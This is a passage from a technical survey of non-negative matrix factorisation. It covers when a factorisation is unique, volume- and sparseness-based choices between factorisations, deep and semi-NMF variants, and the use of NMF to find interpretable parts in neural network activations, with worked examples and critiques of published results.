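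Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, used this geometry to find out when NMF has a single answer. They began with a case that has more than one, in which there are as many parts as pixels and no pixel is ever completely dark. The data then lie strictly inside the non-negative region. The coordinate axes can serve as the parts, but so can the edges of a slightly narrower cone, each with 1 + δ in one pixel and a small δ in all the others.

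Data can prevent this without filling the whole region. Donoho and Stodden described an "ice-cream cone", a round cone that touches each wall of the non-negative region along one ray. With three or more pixels, this cone leaves the corners of the region empty, but the only cone of p parts that contains it and stays inside the region is the region itself.

### Stick figures with a torso

Photographs have far more pixels than parts, and for that case Donoho and Stodden set three conditions:

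- *Generative model.* Every image is a non-negative sum of parts from a fixed list, where each part is one limb in one position.
- *Separability.* Each part has a pixel that no other part lights.
- *Complete factorial sampling.* The collection contains every combination of limb positions.

With m limbs in q positions each, there are mq parts and qᵐ images. Donoho and Stodden proved that only one cone with mq parts contains all the images and includes only non-negative images in the span of the true parts. Separability gives each part a pixel that no other part uses. That pixel would be negative in any image that used the part in a negative amount, so every non-negative image in the span lies inside the true cone, and a rival cone can't be larger. Complete sampling prevents a rival from being smaller, since it supplies many images that lack any given part.

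The theorem as they state it fails in the smallest case, two limbs with two positions each. This case has four images and four parts, so the images themselves can serve as the parts and reproduce the data as exactly as the limbs do. This cannot happen in Swimmer, the set of stick figures they built as a test, because it has 256 images and only 16 parts.

Each 32 × 32 pixel image in Swimmer shows a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions. It did not recover the torso as a separate part, and "ghosts" of the torso appeared in several limb parts.

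The torso breaks the rules because it appears unchanged in every image. Each image also contains exactly one position of the left arm, so adding the torso to all four left-arm parts still reproduces every image. The torso can instead be split between limbs, for example half on the left arm and half on the right leg, as long as the shares add up to one. Adding a 17th part does not make the decomposition unique, because that part can take any share of the torso, from none to all.

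### Identifiability without pure examples

The four-image example in the plane had a unique factorisation because each part had a pixel of its own and a pure example, an image that contained only that part. This condition is called two-sided separability. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) derives a uniqueness criterion for tables with any number of dimensions, which reduces to two-sided separability for an ordinary two-dimensional table. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), most data sets do not satisfy this condition.

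The sufficiently scattered condition asks for less. It treats each row of U as a point with r coordinates, one for each part, and requires the cone of these points to contain every u with

u₁ + … + uᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) · √(u₁² + … + uᵣ²)

This is Donoho and Stodden's ice-cream cone again, now in the space of coefficients. A second, milder requirement excludes borderline cases in which the data only just enclose the cone. With three parts, dividing each row of U by its sum turns every example into a point in a triangle whose corners represent pure examples. The polygon around the points must contain the circle inscribed in the triangle. With more parts, the circle becomes a sphere, as *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes.

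Suppose six examples have the coefficients (3, 1, 0) in all six possible orders. None is pure, since the main part makes up only three quarters of each example. The six points form a hexagon, which is the triangle with each corner cut off where that corner's part has a share of ¾. The circle reaches a share of at most ⅔, so it lies inside the hexagon. With (3, 2, 0) instead, the cuts come at a share of 0.6 and remove some of the circle, so the condition fails.

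The same test applies to W, with pixels in place of examples. If both U and W pass and r equals the ordinary rank of A, the exact factorisation is unique. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) calls this theorem one of the most relaxed of its kind. Let the six columns of W also be (3, 1, 0) in its six orders. Then A is a 6 × 6 table in which every row contains 10, 9, 6, 3, 3 and 1 in some order. It has no zeros, no pure examples and no pixel that belongs to only one part, yet only one set of three parts fits it. Strictly positive data rule out uniqueness when there are as many parts as pixels, but not when there are fewer parts.

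The zeros have to be in the factors. Each part must be absent from at least r − 1 examples and dark in at least r − 1 pixels. This is necessary but far from sufficient, and checking the full condition is NP-hard. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, nevertheless found a way to check it for modest numbers of parts. They begin with an easier test, which a linear program can answer: whether the cone of the rows of U contains each vector with one zero and ones everywhere else. If it does, they solve

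maximise ‖x‖ subject to x₁ + … + xᵣ = 1 and Ux ≥ 0

Each admissible x describes a flat wall with all the examples on one side, and the wall cuts into the sphere if x is longer than 1. In the three-part case, the x for the wall across a corner has length 0.87 for the (3, 1, 0) examples and 1.17 for the (3, 2, 0) examples, although both sets pass the easier test.

Gillis and Luce solved the problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. On synthetic matrices with up to 10 parts, it took a few seconds on average. With 20 parts, it often hit a five-minute limit unless each example used very few parts. They then factorised five images taken at many wavelengths, with three to seven materials each, and checked the coefficients. Three images passed the full test, Terrain passed only the easier one, and Samson failed both.

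### Choosing by volume

Those five images needed a theorem with lighter requirements, because the spectrum of a material such as soil may have no zeros at all, and then W cannot be sufficiently scattered. Analysts in this position add a preference. Among all the exact factorisations, minimum-volume NMF picks the one with the smallest

det(WWᵀ)

The square root of this determinant, divided by r!, is the volume of the solid whose corners are the origin and the r parts. The analyst has to fix the scale first, for instance by making the entries of each part sum to one, because otherwise shrinking the parts and enlarging the coefficients would always reduce the volume. If U is sufficiently scattered, the minimum-volume solution recovers the true parts, even if W has no zeros.

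Intuitively, the true parts should fit tightly around the data. For the images (1, 2) and (2, 1), with parts scaled to sum to one, the square root of the determinant is 1 if the parts are the axes and ⅓ if they are the images themselves, so the minimum-volume solution is the images.

With noisy data, the program has to trade volume against fit, and usually minimises

‖A − UW‖² + λ log det(WWᵀ + δI)

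where λ sets the weight of the volume and a small δ keeps the logarithm finite. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe how this can go wrong. In the Samson image, which shows water, soil and trees, water reflects so little light that distorting its spectrum hardly affects the fit. Shrinking that spectrum is therefore a cheap way to reduce the volume. At λ = 1 the water part had 24 zeros, although there is no wavelength at which water absorbs all light, and at λ = 50 it had 36. In another image, Moffett, one of the three parts collapsed to zero at λ = 50.

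Vu Thanh and Gillis propose maximising the volume of the coefficients, det(UᵀU), instead. Without noise the two criteria are equivalent, because inserting Q multiplies det(UᵀU) by det(Q)² and divides det(WWᵀ) by the same number. With noise, maximising det(UᵀU) does not favour shrinking a faint part, as minimising det(WWᵀ) does. Giving it too much weight instead leaves each example with a single part, in groups of equal size, which amounts to clustering. They added a normalised version that allows unequal groups.

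*Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (Qi, Chen and van der Heijden, March 2026) uses nearly the same name for the opposite preference. It maximises the volume of the parts, which in the two-image case means choosing the axes. The method is meant for highly mixed data, in which every example contains some of every part. Such data lie strictly inside the true cone, so minimising volume produces a cone that is too narrow and returns mixtures of the true parts. The paper's uniqueness theorem places the scattering condition on W instead of U, so the coefficients may all be positive but the parts must contain zeros.

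Qi and colleagues tested this on artificial sediment samples made from four known grain-size curves, with no coefficient equal to zero. Minimum volume returned a first part that mixed about 0.917 of the true first curve with 0.049 of the third and 0.032 of the fourth, and it had a second peak that the true curve lacks. Maximum volume came closer to the true curves. It also recovered the parts in three simulated data sets, though they had built those parts to satisfy the scattering condition.

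On the 1999 face photographs, again with 49 parts, maximum volume gave much sparser parts than minimum volume, including several versions of eyes and noses. The logarithm of the determinant was −90.4 for maximum volume and −107.8 for minimum volume, but this difference shows only that the program increased the volume as intended. Nobody knows the correct parts of these faces, so Qi and colleagues judged the images by eye. They did not show plain NMF results for comparison.

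The choice between small and large volume depends on whether the analyst expects the zeros in the coefficients or in the parts. As the two-image case shows, the data are not always enough to make this choice.

### Whole faces from plain NMF

Hoyer faced the same choice in 2004, in terms of sparseness rather than volume. Plain NMF gave him whole faces on ORL, the 400 Olivetti photographs, an effect that Li and colleagues had reported in 2001 and attributed mainly to less careful alignment. Hoyer did not vary the alignment alone, and ORL is also much smaller than Lee and Seung's set. Plain NMF can succeed on other photographs. Fu and colleagues ran it with 49 parts on 13,232 pictures from the LFW collection and obtained recognisable pieces of faces, also judged by eye.

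Hoyer's remedy was to let the user set the sparseness. For a vector x with n entries he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xⱼ| / √(Σxⱼ²)) / (√n − 1)

A vector's sparseness is 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries are equal in size. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) has a sparseness of 0.59. The user chooses a sparseness for the parts, the coefficients or both. After each gradient step, the program replaces the vector with the nearest non-negative one that has the required sum and length, which together fix its sparseness.

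When the sparseness of the parts learned from the ORL faces was set to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75, they changed from whole faces to local features. The setting partly explains this change. An evenly lit patch covers about a quarter of the image at a sparseness of 0.5 and about 6% at 0.75, so no part could have been an evenly lit face. But the same pixels scattered at random would be just as sparse as a compact patch, so their grouping into facial features comes from the photographs.

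Hoyer could also make the parts disappear on Lee and Seung's well-aligned faces by requiring a sparseness of 0.8 from the coefficients instead of the parts. Each coefficient then had to represent more of a face, and the result resembled the prototypes of vector quantisation. But sparse coefficients worked better for small patches of natural scenes. Plain NMF represented the patches with round blobs, while adding a coefficient sparseness of 0.85 produced oriented edges and lines instead. The user has to know which factor should be sparse, because NMF does not determine this.

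### Parts of either sign

Semi-NMF lets the parts leave the non-negative region, so there is no outer wall, and one can always widen the cone around the data. Uniqueness then has to come from some further preference. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, studied a preference for economy in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Their autoencoder has one hidden layer, whose activations z may not be negative. Weights and constants lead into the layer and out of it, and they may have either sign. Among all such networks that reproduce the data exactly, the best one minimises

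average of ‖z‖² + λ (‖input weights‖² + ‖output weights‖²)

This is semi-NMF with an added constant and a penalty on large values. Suppose the data are A = UW, where the columns of U are the true sources and their entries may be positive or negative. The question is whether each hidden unit in the best network matches a single source, up to scale and a constant shift.

Dorrell and colleagues proved that this happens if and only if the sources are "tightly scattered". The condition applies after subtracting each source's mean and flipping its sign if its minimum is then further from zero than its maximum. The smallest convex shape around the resulting points must contain a certain ellipsoid and touch it only along the axes. Along each axis, the ellipsoid extends as far as that source falls below its mean. The ellipsoid's tilt depends on the correlations between the sources, the inner products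 between the parts, and λ.

For two uncorrelated sources that range from −1 to 1, with perpendicular parts, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1. If the sources vary freely, their values fill a square. The square contains the circle, so the network separates the sources. If the sources are never both extreme at once, their values may fill only a diamond with corners on the axes. The circle sticks out of the diamond, so the best network mixes the two sources in its units. When the parts are not perpendicular, the ellipsoid's tilt changes, which can cause mixing or prevent it. Simulated networks behaved as predicted.

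According to Dorrell and colleagues, this is the first condition for any form of semi-NMF that is both necessary and sufficient. The sufficiently scattered condition is only sufficient, so data that fail it may still have a unique factorisation. The new result holds only for this objective and for data that are exactly linear in their sources, not for semi-NMF in general.

### What one could check in a trained network

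Nobody knows the true parts in a trained network's activations, so an analyst cannot verify several of these conditions, including that a layer's activations arose by addition and that the inputs covered every combination of parts. The tight scattering condition also refers to the true sources, so an analyst could only check whether estimated sources are consistent with it.

Other conditions concern the U and W that an algorithm returns, so an analyst can check them. The quickest test is to count zeros. Each part should have a zero coefficient in at least r − 1 rows of U and, where the guarantee depends on W, a zero entry for at least r − 1 units. The analyst can also look through the two matrices to see whether each part has a unit of its own and a pure example. The analyst can then run the linear program and, when there are about ten parts, Gillis and Luce's full check.

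Running more inputs through the network adds rows to the coefficient matrix U, which should make U more likely to be sufficiently scattered. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a factor with more rows is more likely to meet this condition if its rows come from a suitable random distribution. More inputs don't help the parts matrix W meet the condition, because the number of units in the layer fixes its number of columns. Minimum volume avoids the condition on W, but a pattern of activity that accompanies every input would cause the same trouble as Swimmer's torso.

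Passing the full check would still prove less than it seems to, because activations never fit a small number of parts exactly and, as Gillis and Luce note, their guarantee covers the reconstruction UW, not the noisy data. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm's criterion, such as minimum volume, suits the data.

A further theorem by Dorrell and colleagues needs only the activations. If a layer's non-negative activations are spread widely enough around one of a family of ellipsoids, any rotation that does more than reorder the units makes some activation negative. The theorem concerns whether the individual units are a natural set of axes, which an analyst could test without running NMF.

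Researchers have so far run these checks on easier cases than a trained classifier or language model. Gillis and Luce used synthetic matrices and the five multi-wavelength images. Dorrell and colleagues used small simulated networks and idealised grid cells (neurons that respond to an animal's position).

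## Stacking factorisations and training non-negative networks

Lee and Seung thought that harder images would need a model with several levels, in which parts consist of smaller parts. One way to add a level to NMF is to factorise one of its two outputs again. Factorising the coefficients, U₁ ≈ U₂W₂, finds groups of parts that tend to occur together, and the full model becomes

A ≈ U₂W₂W₁

The rows of W₁ are small parts. Each row of W₂ lists how much of every small part goes into a larger part, and U₂ holds the amounts of the larger parts in each example. For images of faces, W₁ might contain an eyelid and a pupil, and W₂ might combine them into an eye.

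The alternative is to factorise the parts, W₁ ≈ CV, which builds every part from a smaller set of pieces V. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, prefer this version for radar images. The rows of V are viewable images, while a row of W₂ is only a list of weights. This advantage is limited because the larger parts W₂W₁ are images too.

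### Depth alone does not improve the fit

If W₂ and W₁ have no negative entries, neither does their product, so U₂(W₂W₁) is an ordinary NMF with W₂W₁ as its matrix of parts. However many levels a model has, it cannot fit the data better than the best single factorisation with as many parts as its narrowest level.

In the earlier four-pixel example, the parts were (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A two-level model can use the four separate pixels as small parts and pair them in W₂. It can also put the two halves in W₁ and copy them unchanged in W₂. Both versions give the same product and the same error, so minimising the error does not favour the one with a real hierarchy.

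A constraint on one of the levels can decide between them. If the analyst allows only one non-zero pixel in each row of W₁, the halves cannot appear there, and the pairing has to happen in W₂. A nonlinear function g between the levels, as in A ≈ g(U₂W₂)W₁, can also stop the two matrices from merging, but ReLU does not, because it leaves the non-negative product U₂W₂ unchanged. Giving each level a different rank does not improve the fit either, but it lets the analyst describe the same data at several degrees of coarseness, for instance as 30 small groups that combine into 20 and then into 10.

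### Deep semi-NMF

In *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015), Trigeorgis, Bousmalis and colleagues stacked semi-NMF, the variant that allows parts of either sign. They applied it to photographs of faces, hoping that the lowest level would group the photographs by pose, the next by expression and the top one by identity.

Training starts one level at a time. The algorithm computes a semi-NMF of the data, A ≈ U₁W₁, then a semi-NMF of the coefficients, U₁ ≈ U₂W₂, and so on up to the top level m. It then tunes all levels together to reduce

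½‖A − UₘWₘ…W₂W₁‖²

For this it visits the levels in turn. At level i, let Φ be the product of the parts matrices below, Wᵢ₋₁…W₁, and let Ũᵢ be the coefficients rebuilt from above, UₘWₘ…Wᵢ₊₁. With everything else fixed, the best Wᵢ comes from least squares:

Wᵢ ← Ũᵢ⁺ A Φ⁺

where the superscript + marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for matrices that are not square. The coefficients follow the square-root rule of Ding and colleagues, with a product of parts matrices in place of W.

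Trigeorgis and colleagues also require the intermediate coefficients U₁, …, Uₘ₋₁ to be non-negative, arguing that this keeps the model from collapsing into a single semi-NMF. But the requirement does not change how well the model can fit. If the lower levels are at least as wide as the top one, any single semi-NMF can be written as a stack that meets the requirement, with W₁ holding the parts and the other levels passing the coefficients through unchanged. The tuning step also does not strictly enforce non-negativity, because the matrices above W₁ may have entries of either sign, which can make the rebuilt coefficients Ũᵢ negative.

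They tested the model on two sets of faces: CMU PIE, with 2,856 images of 68 people under different lighting, and XM2VTS, with 2,360 frontal images of 295 people. They reported that the top-level coefficients grouped the photographs by identity better than single-level semi-NMF and the other NMF variants they tried. This supports using the method to cluster faces, but it is weak evidence for the hierarchy. CMU PIE had labels only for identity, so it could not show whether a lower level had captured something else, such as expression.

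Nothing in the objective assigns pose to one level and expression to another. A second version of the model does this with labels. It adds a penalty to each level,

λᵢ Σⱼₗ Sⱼₗ ‖uⱼ − uₗ‖²

where uⱼ and uₗ are the coefficients of two photographs at that level, and Sⱼₗ is 1 if they share a label and 0 otherwise. Using pose labels at the first level, expression at the second and identity at the third pulls photographs with the same label together at the level meant for it. Photographs without labels add nothing to the penalty, so a partly labelled collection is enough. A third version places a nonlinear function between the levels and trains by gradient descent.

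### Training the levels together

Zhang and colleagues report that the accuracy of earlier deep NMF models for radar images falls noticeably when the models have more than three levels. They blame level-by-level training. Each factorisation leaves a residual and may settle in a poor local optimum, and the next level can only factorise the result.

Their remedy is a multiplicative update that always refers to the original data. For any matrix M in the chain, let L be the product of the matrices to its left and R the product of those to its right, so that A ≈ LMR. The update, with the multiplication and division done entry by entry, is

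M ← M · (LᵀARᵀ) / (LᵀLMRRᵀ)

The formula becomes Lee and Seung's rule for U at the left end of the chain, where L drops out, and their rule for W at the right end, where R drops out. A few rounds of level-by-level factorisation provide the starting values.

Zhang and colleagues report better recognition and stability than earlier deep NMF methods on MSTAR and OpenSARShip, two collections of radar images. The rule prevents errors from passing up the chain uncorrected, but their claim that it also avoids local optima is too strong, because the problem is still non-convex. They apply their nonlinear function to the data before factorising, not between levels, so the whole chain is still equivalent to a single NMF.

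That equivalence makes it possible to ask whether depth helps training even when it adds nothing to what a model can represent. Seyedi, He and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis*, compared the two directly. Each person's data form a table Aᵢ of connection strengths between brain regions, and the model approximates it by

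Aᵢ ≈ MSᵢMᵀ

M is non-negative and gives each region's membership in ten communities. Sᵢ describes how strongly the communities interact in that person, and may have negative entries. In the deep version, M is the product M₁M₂M₃, which reduces the regions to 30, then 20, then 10 communities. A linear classifier predicts a diagnosis from MᵀAᵢM, which adds up the connections by community.

If every community has a region that belongs only to it and S has full rank, M and S are unique apart from order and scale. The separate layers M₁, M₂ and M₃ are not unique, for the same reason that the toy images did not determine whether W₁ or W₂ contained the pairing. An analyst can therefore justify interpreting the ten final communities but not the 30 or 20 intermediate ones.

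The deep version was more accurate than the single-layer one on all three datasets: 87.5% against 78.6% for HIV infection, 74.0% against 70.0% for bipolar disorder, and 82.4% against 78.5% for Parkinson's disease. Because a single layer can represent the same M, Seyedi and colleagues conclude that depth helps gradient descent find a better solution. The evidence for the largest gain is thin because the HIV set has only 70 people. Each of the ten random test sets contains 14, so the difference amounts to little more than one person per test. Seyedi and colleagues also describe only one training schedule, with a very small learning rate, and do not say whether they looked for a better one for the single-layer model.

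### Autoencoders and unrolled iterations

The brain model resembles an autoencoder because it uses the same non-negative M to summarise the data and to rebuild them. A more usual autoencoder computes coefficients u = ReLU(aE) from an example a and rebuilds the example as uW. If training keeps W non-negative, for instance by setting negative weights to zero after each step, the reconstruction is a sum of parts, as in NMF. However, the coefficients come from one multiplication and a ReLU instead of a non-negative least squares solver.

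For the parts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) from the earlier worked case, the matrix E that gives the least squares coefficients has the rows (⅔, −⅓), (⅓, ⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔). It encodes (2, 5, 3) correctly as (2, 3). For (0, 1, 3), the ReLU only replaces the negative least squares coefficient with zero, so this shortcut misses the best answer, (0, 2), as before.

This encoder needs negative weights to correct for the pixel that the two parts share. An encoder with non-negative weights and no constants can recover the coefficients of every sum of parts only if each part has a pixel that no other part uses, which is the separability condition again. Here the first unit would have to take input only from the first pixel, and the second unit only from the third. This encoder recovers the coefficients of (2, 5, 3) exactly, but it ignores the middle pixel, so it can't use that pixel to reduce the effect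 of noise in the other two.

More layers can bring the encoder closer to the exact solver. Take a gradient step on the squared error and replace any negative coefficient with zero:

u ← ReLU(u(I − ηWWᵀ) + ηaWᵀ)

This is a network layer with weights I − ηWWᵀ, plus a second connection from the input. Running the step T times is the same as passing the example through T such layers, which researchers call "unrolling" the algorithm. Starting from zero with η = ⅓, the example (0, 1, 3) has coefficients (⅓, 4/3) after one layer, (0, 5/3) after two and (0, 17/9) after three, approaching the correct (0, 2). In an unrolled network, training can adjust the matrices in each layer so that a few layers achieve what would otherwise take many iterations. But once the layers no longer use the same W, they may no longer solve any least squares problem.

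### NMF inside a classifier

A network can also run NMF as one of its own steps. Yan, Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, did this in a classifier for aerial photographs of scenes such as airports and farmland. Its convolutional layers turn each photograph into an 8 × 8 grid with 640 activations at every position, all non-negative after a ReLU. Such a classifier normally averages the 64 positions into one vector, which gives a patch of empty grass the same weight as a patch of runway. Yan and colleagues use NMF to weight them differently:

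1. The 64 positions become the rows of A. NNDSVD, in the variant that fills zeros with a small positive number, supplies starting values for five parts.
2. The program updates W once and then U once, using Lee and Seung's rules.
3. It divides each row of U by its sum, which gives the share of each part at each position.
4. It scores each part by the average length of the activation vectors at its positions, then rescales the scores so that the weakest part gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.
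5. The weight of a position is the sum of its shares multiplied by the scores. The weighted average of the 64 positions goes to the classifier.

During training, gradients flow back through the single update to the convolutional layers, while the program treats the NNDSVD values as constants. The module has no weights of its own. It computes new parts for each image, so the second part of one image need not correspond to the second part of another.

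The order of the positions does not affect the result, so turning the grid by 90 degrees simply turns the weights with it. The convolutional layers do not have this property, and Yan and colleagues therefore also trained the network on rotated copies of each photograph. In the test, the classifier had to choose between five classes that were absent from training, given one labelled photograph of each. Its accuracy, in per cent over 2,000 trials, was:

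| How positions are weighted | Rotated copies | NWPU-RESISC45 | AID | UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | no | 69.19 | 73.20 | 55.28 |
| By NMF parts | no | 69.85 | 73.73 | 53.31 |
| Equally | yes | 70.33 | 74.39 | 56.32 |
| One by one, by activation length | yes | 71.86 | 74.87 | not tested |
| By NMF parts | yes | 71.70 | 75.73 | 53.70 |

NMF and rotated copies together raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on the two larger datasets. The fourth row is the most informative comparison because its method weights strong activations more heavily without grouping them into parts. On NWPU-RESISC45, this method did as well as NMF, and NMF was only 0.36 points ahead when the classifier had five labelled photographs per class. On AID, grouping added 0.86 points with one labelled photograph per class. On UC Merced, with only 1,000 training images, NMF lowered accuracy with or without rotated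 copies. Yan and colleagues suggest that the network saw too few images to learn activations that separate objects from background.

Each network had only one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point could come from random initialisation. The gains were largest for scene classes with a few distinct objects, such as airports and running tracks, while forests and car parks lost some accuracy.

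### Training for non-negative features

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It takes two altered versions of the same image, for example with different crops or colours, and makes their feature vectors similar, while making those of unrelated images dissimilar. One common objective for a network f is to minimise

−2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x′))²

where x and x⁺ come from the same image and x′ is drawn independently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, start from the known result that this is matrix factorisation in disguise. Let P(x, x′) be the probability of drawing x and x′ as a pair from the same image, and P(x) the probability of drawing x at all. Up to a constant, the objective equals ‖B − FFᵀ‖², where

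Bₓₓ′ = P(x, x′) / √(P(x)P(x′))

and the row of F for x is √P(x) · f(x). All entries of B are non-negative, so requiring f(x) ≥ 0 turns the problem into an NMF in which both factors are the same matrix. B has a row for every possible altered image, far too many for an NMF algorithm, but the network only needs a sample of pairs at each step. To meet the constraint, Wang and colleagues put a ReLU on the network's output.

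Without the non-negativity constraint, rotating all feature vectors together leaves every product f(x)·f(x′) unchanged, so individual features need not mean anything. The constraint rules out most rotations because they would make some features negative. Wang and colleagues prove that the features are unique, apart from order and scale, if the images come from hidden classes, paired images always share a class and every class has a pure example. If each image belongs to only one class, the ideal features have a single non-zero entry per image, so the method returns clusters, as vector quantisation does, rather than parts that combine.

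In their experiments, about 90% of the features were zero for any given image, compared with almost none in ordinary contrastive learning. The images that activated a feature also belonged to the same class more often. They reported better accuracy when a classifier used the features. However, some features never became active, 86 of 512 in one case. Letting derivatives pass through inactive units increased the variety of features on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worked less well than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

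*Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) identifies a problem with features that several classes share. A photograph of a bird and one of a plane may both contain blue sky. The contrastive objective strengthens a "sky" feature when it compares two versions of the bird photograph and weakens it when it compares the bird with the plane. If features could be negative, a negative product in another feature could offset the sky's contribution to the similarity between bird and plane. Non-negative features don't allow this, so the objective works against the reusable parts that NMF is meant to find. The paper proposes gates that switch features on or off at random, with a penalty that favours few open gates. The gates suppress common features such as the sky instead of preserving them.

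Non-negativity had much less effect on its own in a language model. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and a vector of 256 features for each word. One version allowed features of either sign, another made them positive with softplus (a smooth approximation of ReLU), and a third added a penalty for incoherence. For each feature, this penalty averages the word vectors, giving more weight to the words that activate the feature most, and measures how widely those words are spread around the average. A matching term does the same for each word across features, and further terms ensure that every word has a feature close to it and every feature has a word close to it.

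Gaukstad and colleagues gave the ten most active words of each feature to the language model Claude Opus 4.7 and asked whether all ten shared a category. Over five training runs, Claude accepted an average of 87.6 of the 256 features with the penalty and none with softplus alone. They also used a measure that needs no judge, comparing each feature's 20 most active words with groups of neighbouring words in the model with signed features. Overlap exceeded 50% for an average of 77.4 features with the penalty and 1.0 without it. The model with the penalty predicted 52.4% of the hidden words correctly, against 53.3% for softplus alone and 52.9% for signed features, and took about twice as long to train.

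The score of zero is partly due to a strict test. One rejected feature contained "scotland", "australia", "wales" and "india" but also "moving" and "located". The accepted features also overlap a good deal. In the first run, 19 of the 81 were lists of numbers or years.

The contrast with Wang and colleagues probably has to do with the training objective. Contrastive learning pushes the inner product of two unrelated feature vectors towards zero, and for non-negative vectors this product reaches zero only if they share no active feature. Predicting hidden words creates no such pressure, and the next layer can subtract one positive feature from another. Softplus also never outputs exactly zero.

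Coherence does not make the features unique either. Gaukstad and colleagues trained autoencoders with non-negative hidden features on images of the digits 3 and 7 at 72 angles. With the coherence penalty, some runs separated the digits and others merged them into a single circle of angles, although the features were equally coherent. Adding a penalty on total activation made the separation reliable, with 92% of features responding mainly to one digit, but raised the reconstruction error from 0.009 to 0.014.

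## Finding parts in the activations of an image classifier

Analysts can also apply NMF to a trained classifier without changing its weights. The data are the activations that the classifier computes for a set of images. Most of this work began with convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same detectors, called channels, at every position of a grid. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image, and its activations form one row of A.

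### From the grid to a heat map

Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid and three channels. For one image it outputs (2, 2, 0) at the top left, (1, 2, 1) at the top right, (0, 0, 0) at the bottom left and (0, 3, 3) at the bottom right. With the parts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the four rows of U are (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 3). Arranged on the grid, the first column of U has 2 and 1 in the top row and zeros below, so the first part is at the top of the image, mainly on the left. The second column has 1 at the top right, 3 at the bottom right and zeros on the left, so the second part is on the right, mainly at the bottom.

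Each column, folded into a grid, is a heat map of one part. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* enlarges this map to the size of the photograph by interpolation, but the outlines stay blurred because late layers have coarse grids. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has a 7 × 7 grid. For a standard photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of the heat map therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels.

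*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied NMF to one photograph at a time. A layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, produces tens of thousands of activations per photograph, too many for a person to inspect. NMF reduced them to a few "neuron groups", each consisting of a part and its heat map. Each group's icon is an artificial image that strongly activates the part's channels. The article reports that these groups seemed more meaningful than those from factorisations that allow negative numbers, but it gives no measurements.

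Neuron groups describe only the photograph they came from, and groups from two layers need not correspond. To link two layers, the article's method splits each activation in the earlier layer among the later layer's groups, in proportion to the absolute size of its estimated influence on each. An activation of 6 with influences of 2 and −1 on two later groups becomes two entries, 4 and 2. NMF then factorises the enlarged table, and adding each channel's duplicates together gives parts for the original layer. The method tends to put a channel into separate parts if that channel influences different groups at different positions. The article presents the method as tentative.

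### Parts shared by several images

*Deep Feature Factorization* (DFF) stacks the rows from all images in a set before factorising. The images then share the same parts, and the heat maps show where each part occurs in each image. This is useful for co-segmentation, which means outlining the same object or object part across several images.

DFF's first test used iCoseg, a collection of image sets that each show the same objects on one occasion. The activations came from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In photographs of a gymnast, a single part covered most of her body. With a rank of two, NMF separated her midsection from her limbs. With three, it also distinguished her arms from her legs, and with four it added the beam. DFF also found parts of the Taj Mahal from only five photographs, although the building is not an ImageNet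 class.

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* describes this as a hierarchy of clusters inside the network. But each rank is a separate factorisation, so the parts at rank four need not subdivide those at rank three. According to the paper's automatic labels, one part covered only the gymnast's arms and head at rank three, but at rank four a single part covered her arms, head and torso.

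To score the heat maps, DFF converted them to outlines and compared these with outlines drawn by hand. The score is the area that both outlines cover, as a percentage of the area that at least one of them covers. With a single part per set, the results were:

| Image set | NMF | NMF with sharpened edges | Best of three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
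| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

The paper calls DFF comparable with the earlier methods, but that overstates its results on three of the five sets. Converting the heat maps to outlines may account for some of the gap. DFF keeps every pixel above the 75th percentile of a part's heat maps, so the outlines always cover about a quarter of the set's total area. If an object fills a tenth of that area, DFF can score at most 40, even with perfect heat maps.

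In a looser test, DFF only had to draw a box around the common object. On the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, with 69 to 2,008 images each, its box was acceptable in 42.9% of cases, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. It did well on dogs (67%) and badly on chairs (4%). These were strong results in 2018 for a method with no training of its own, but they are stronger evidence that DFF can locate objects than that the network uses the parts it finds.

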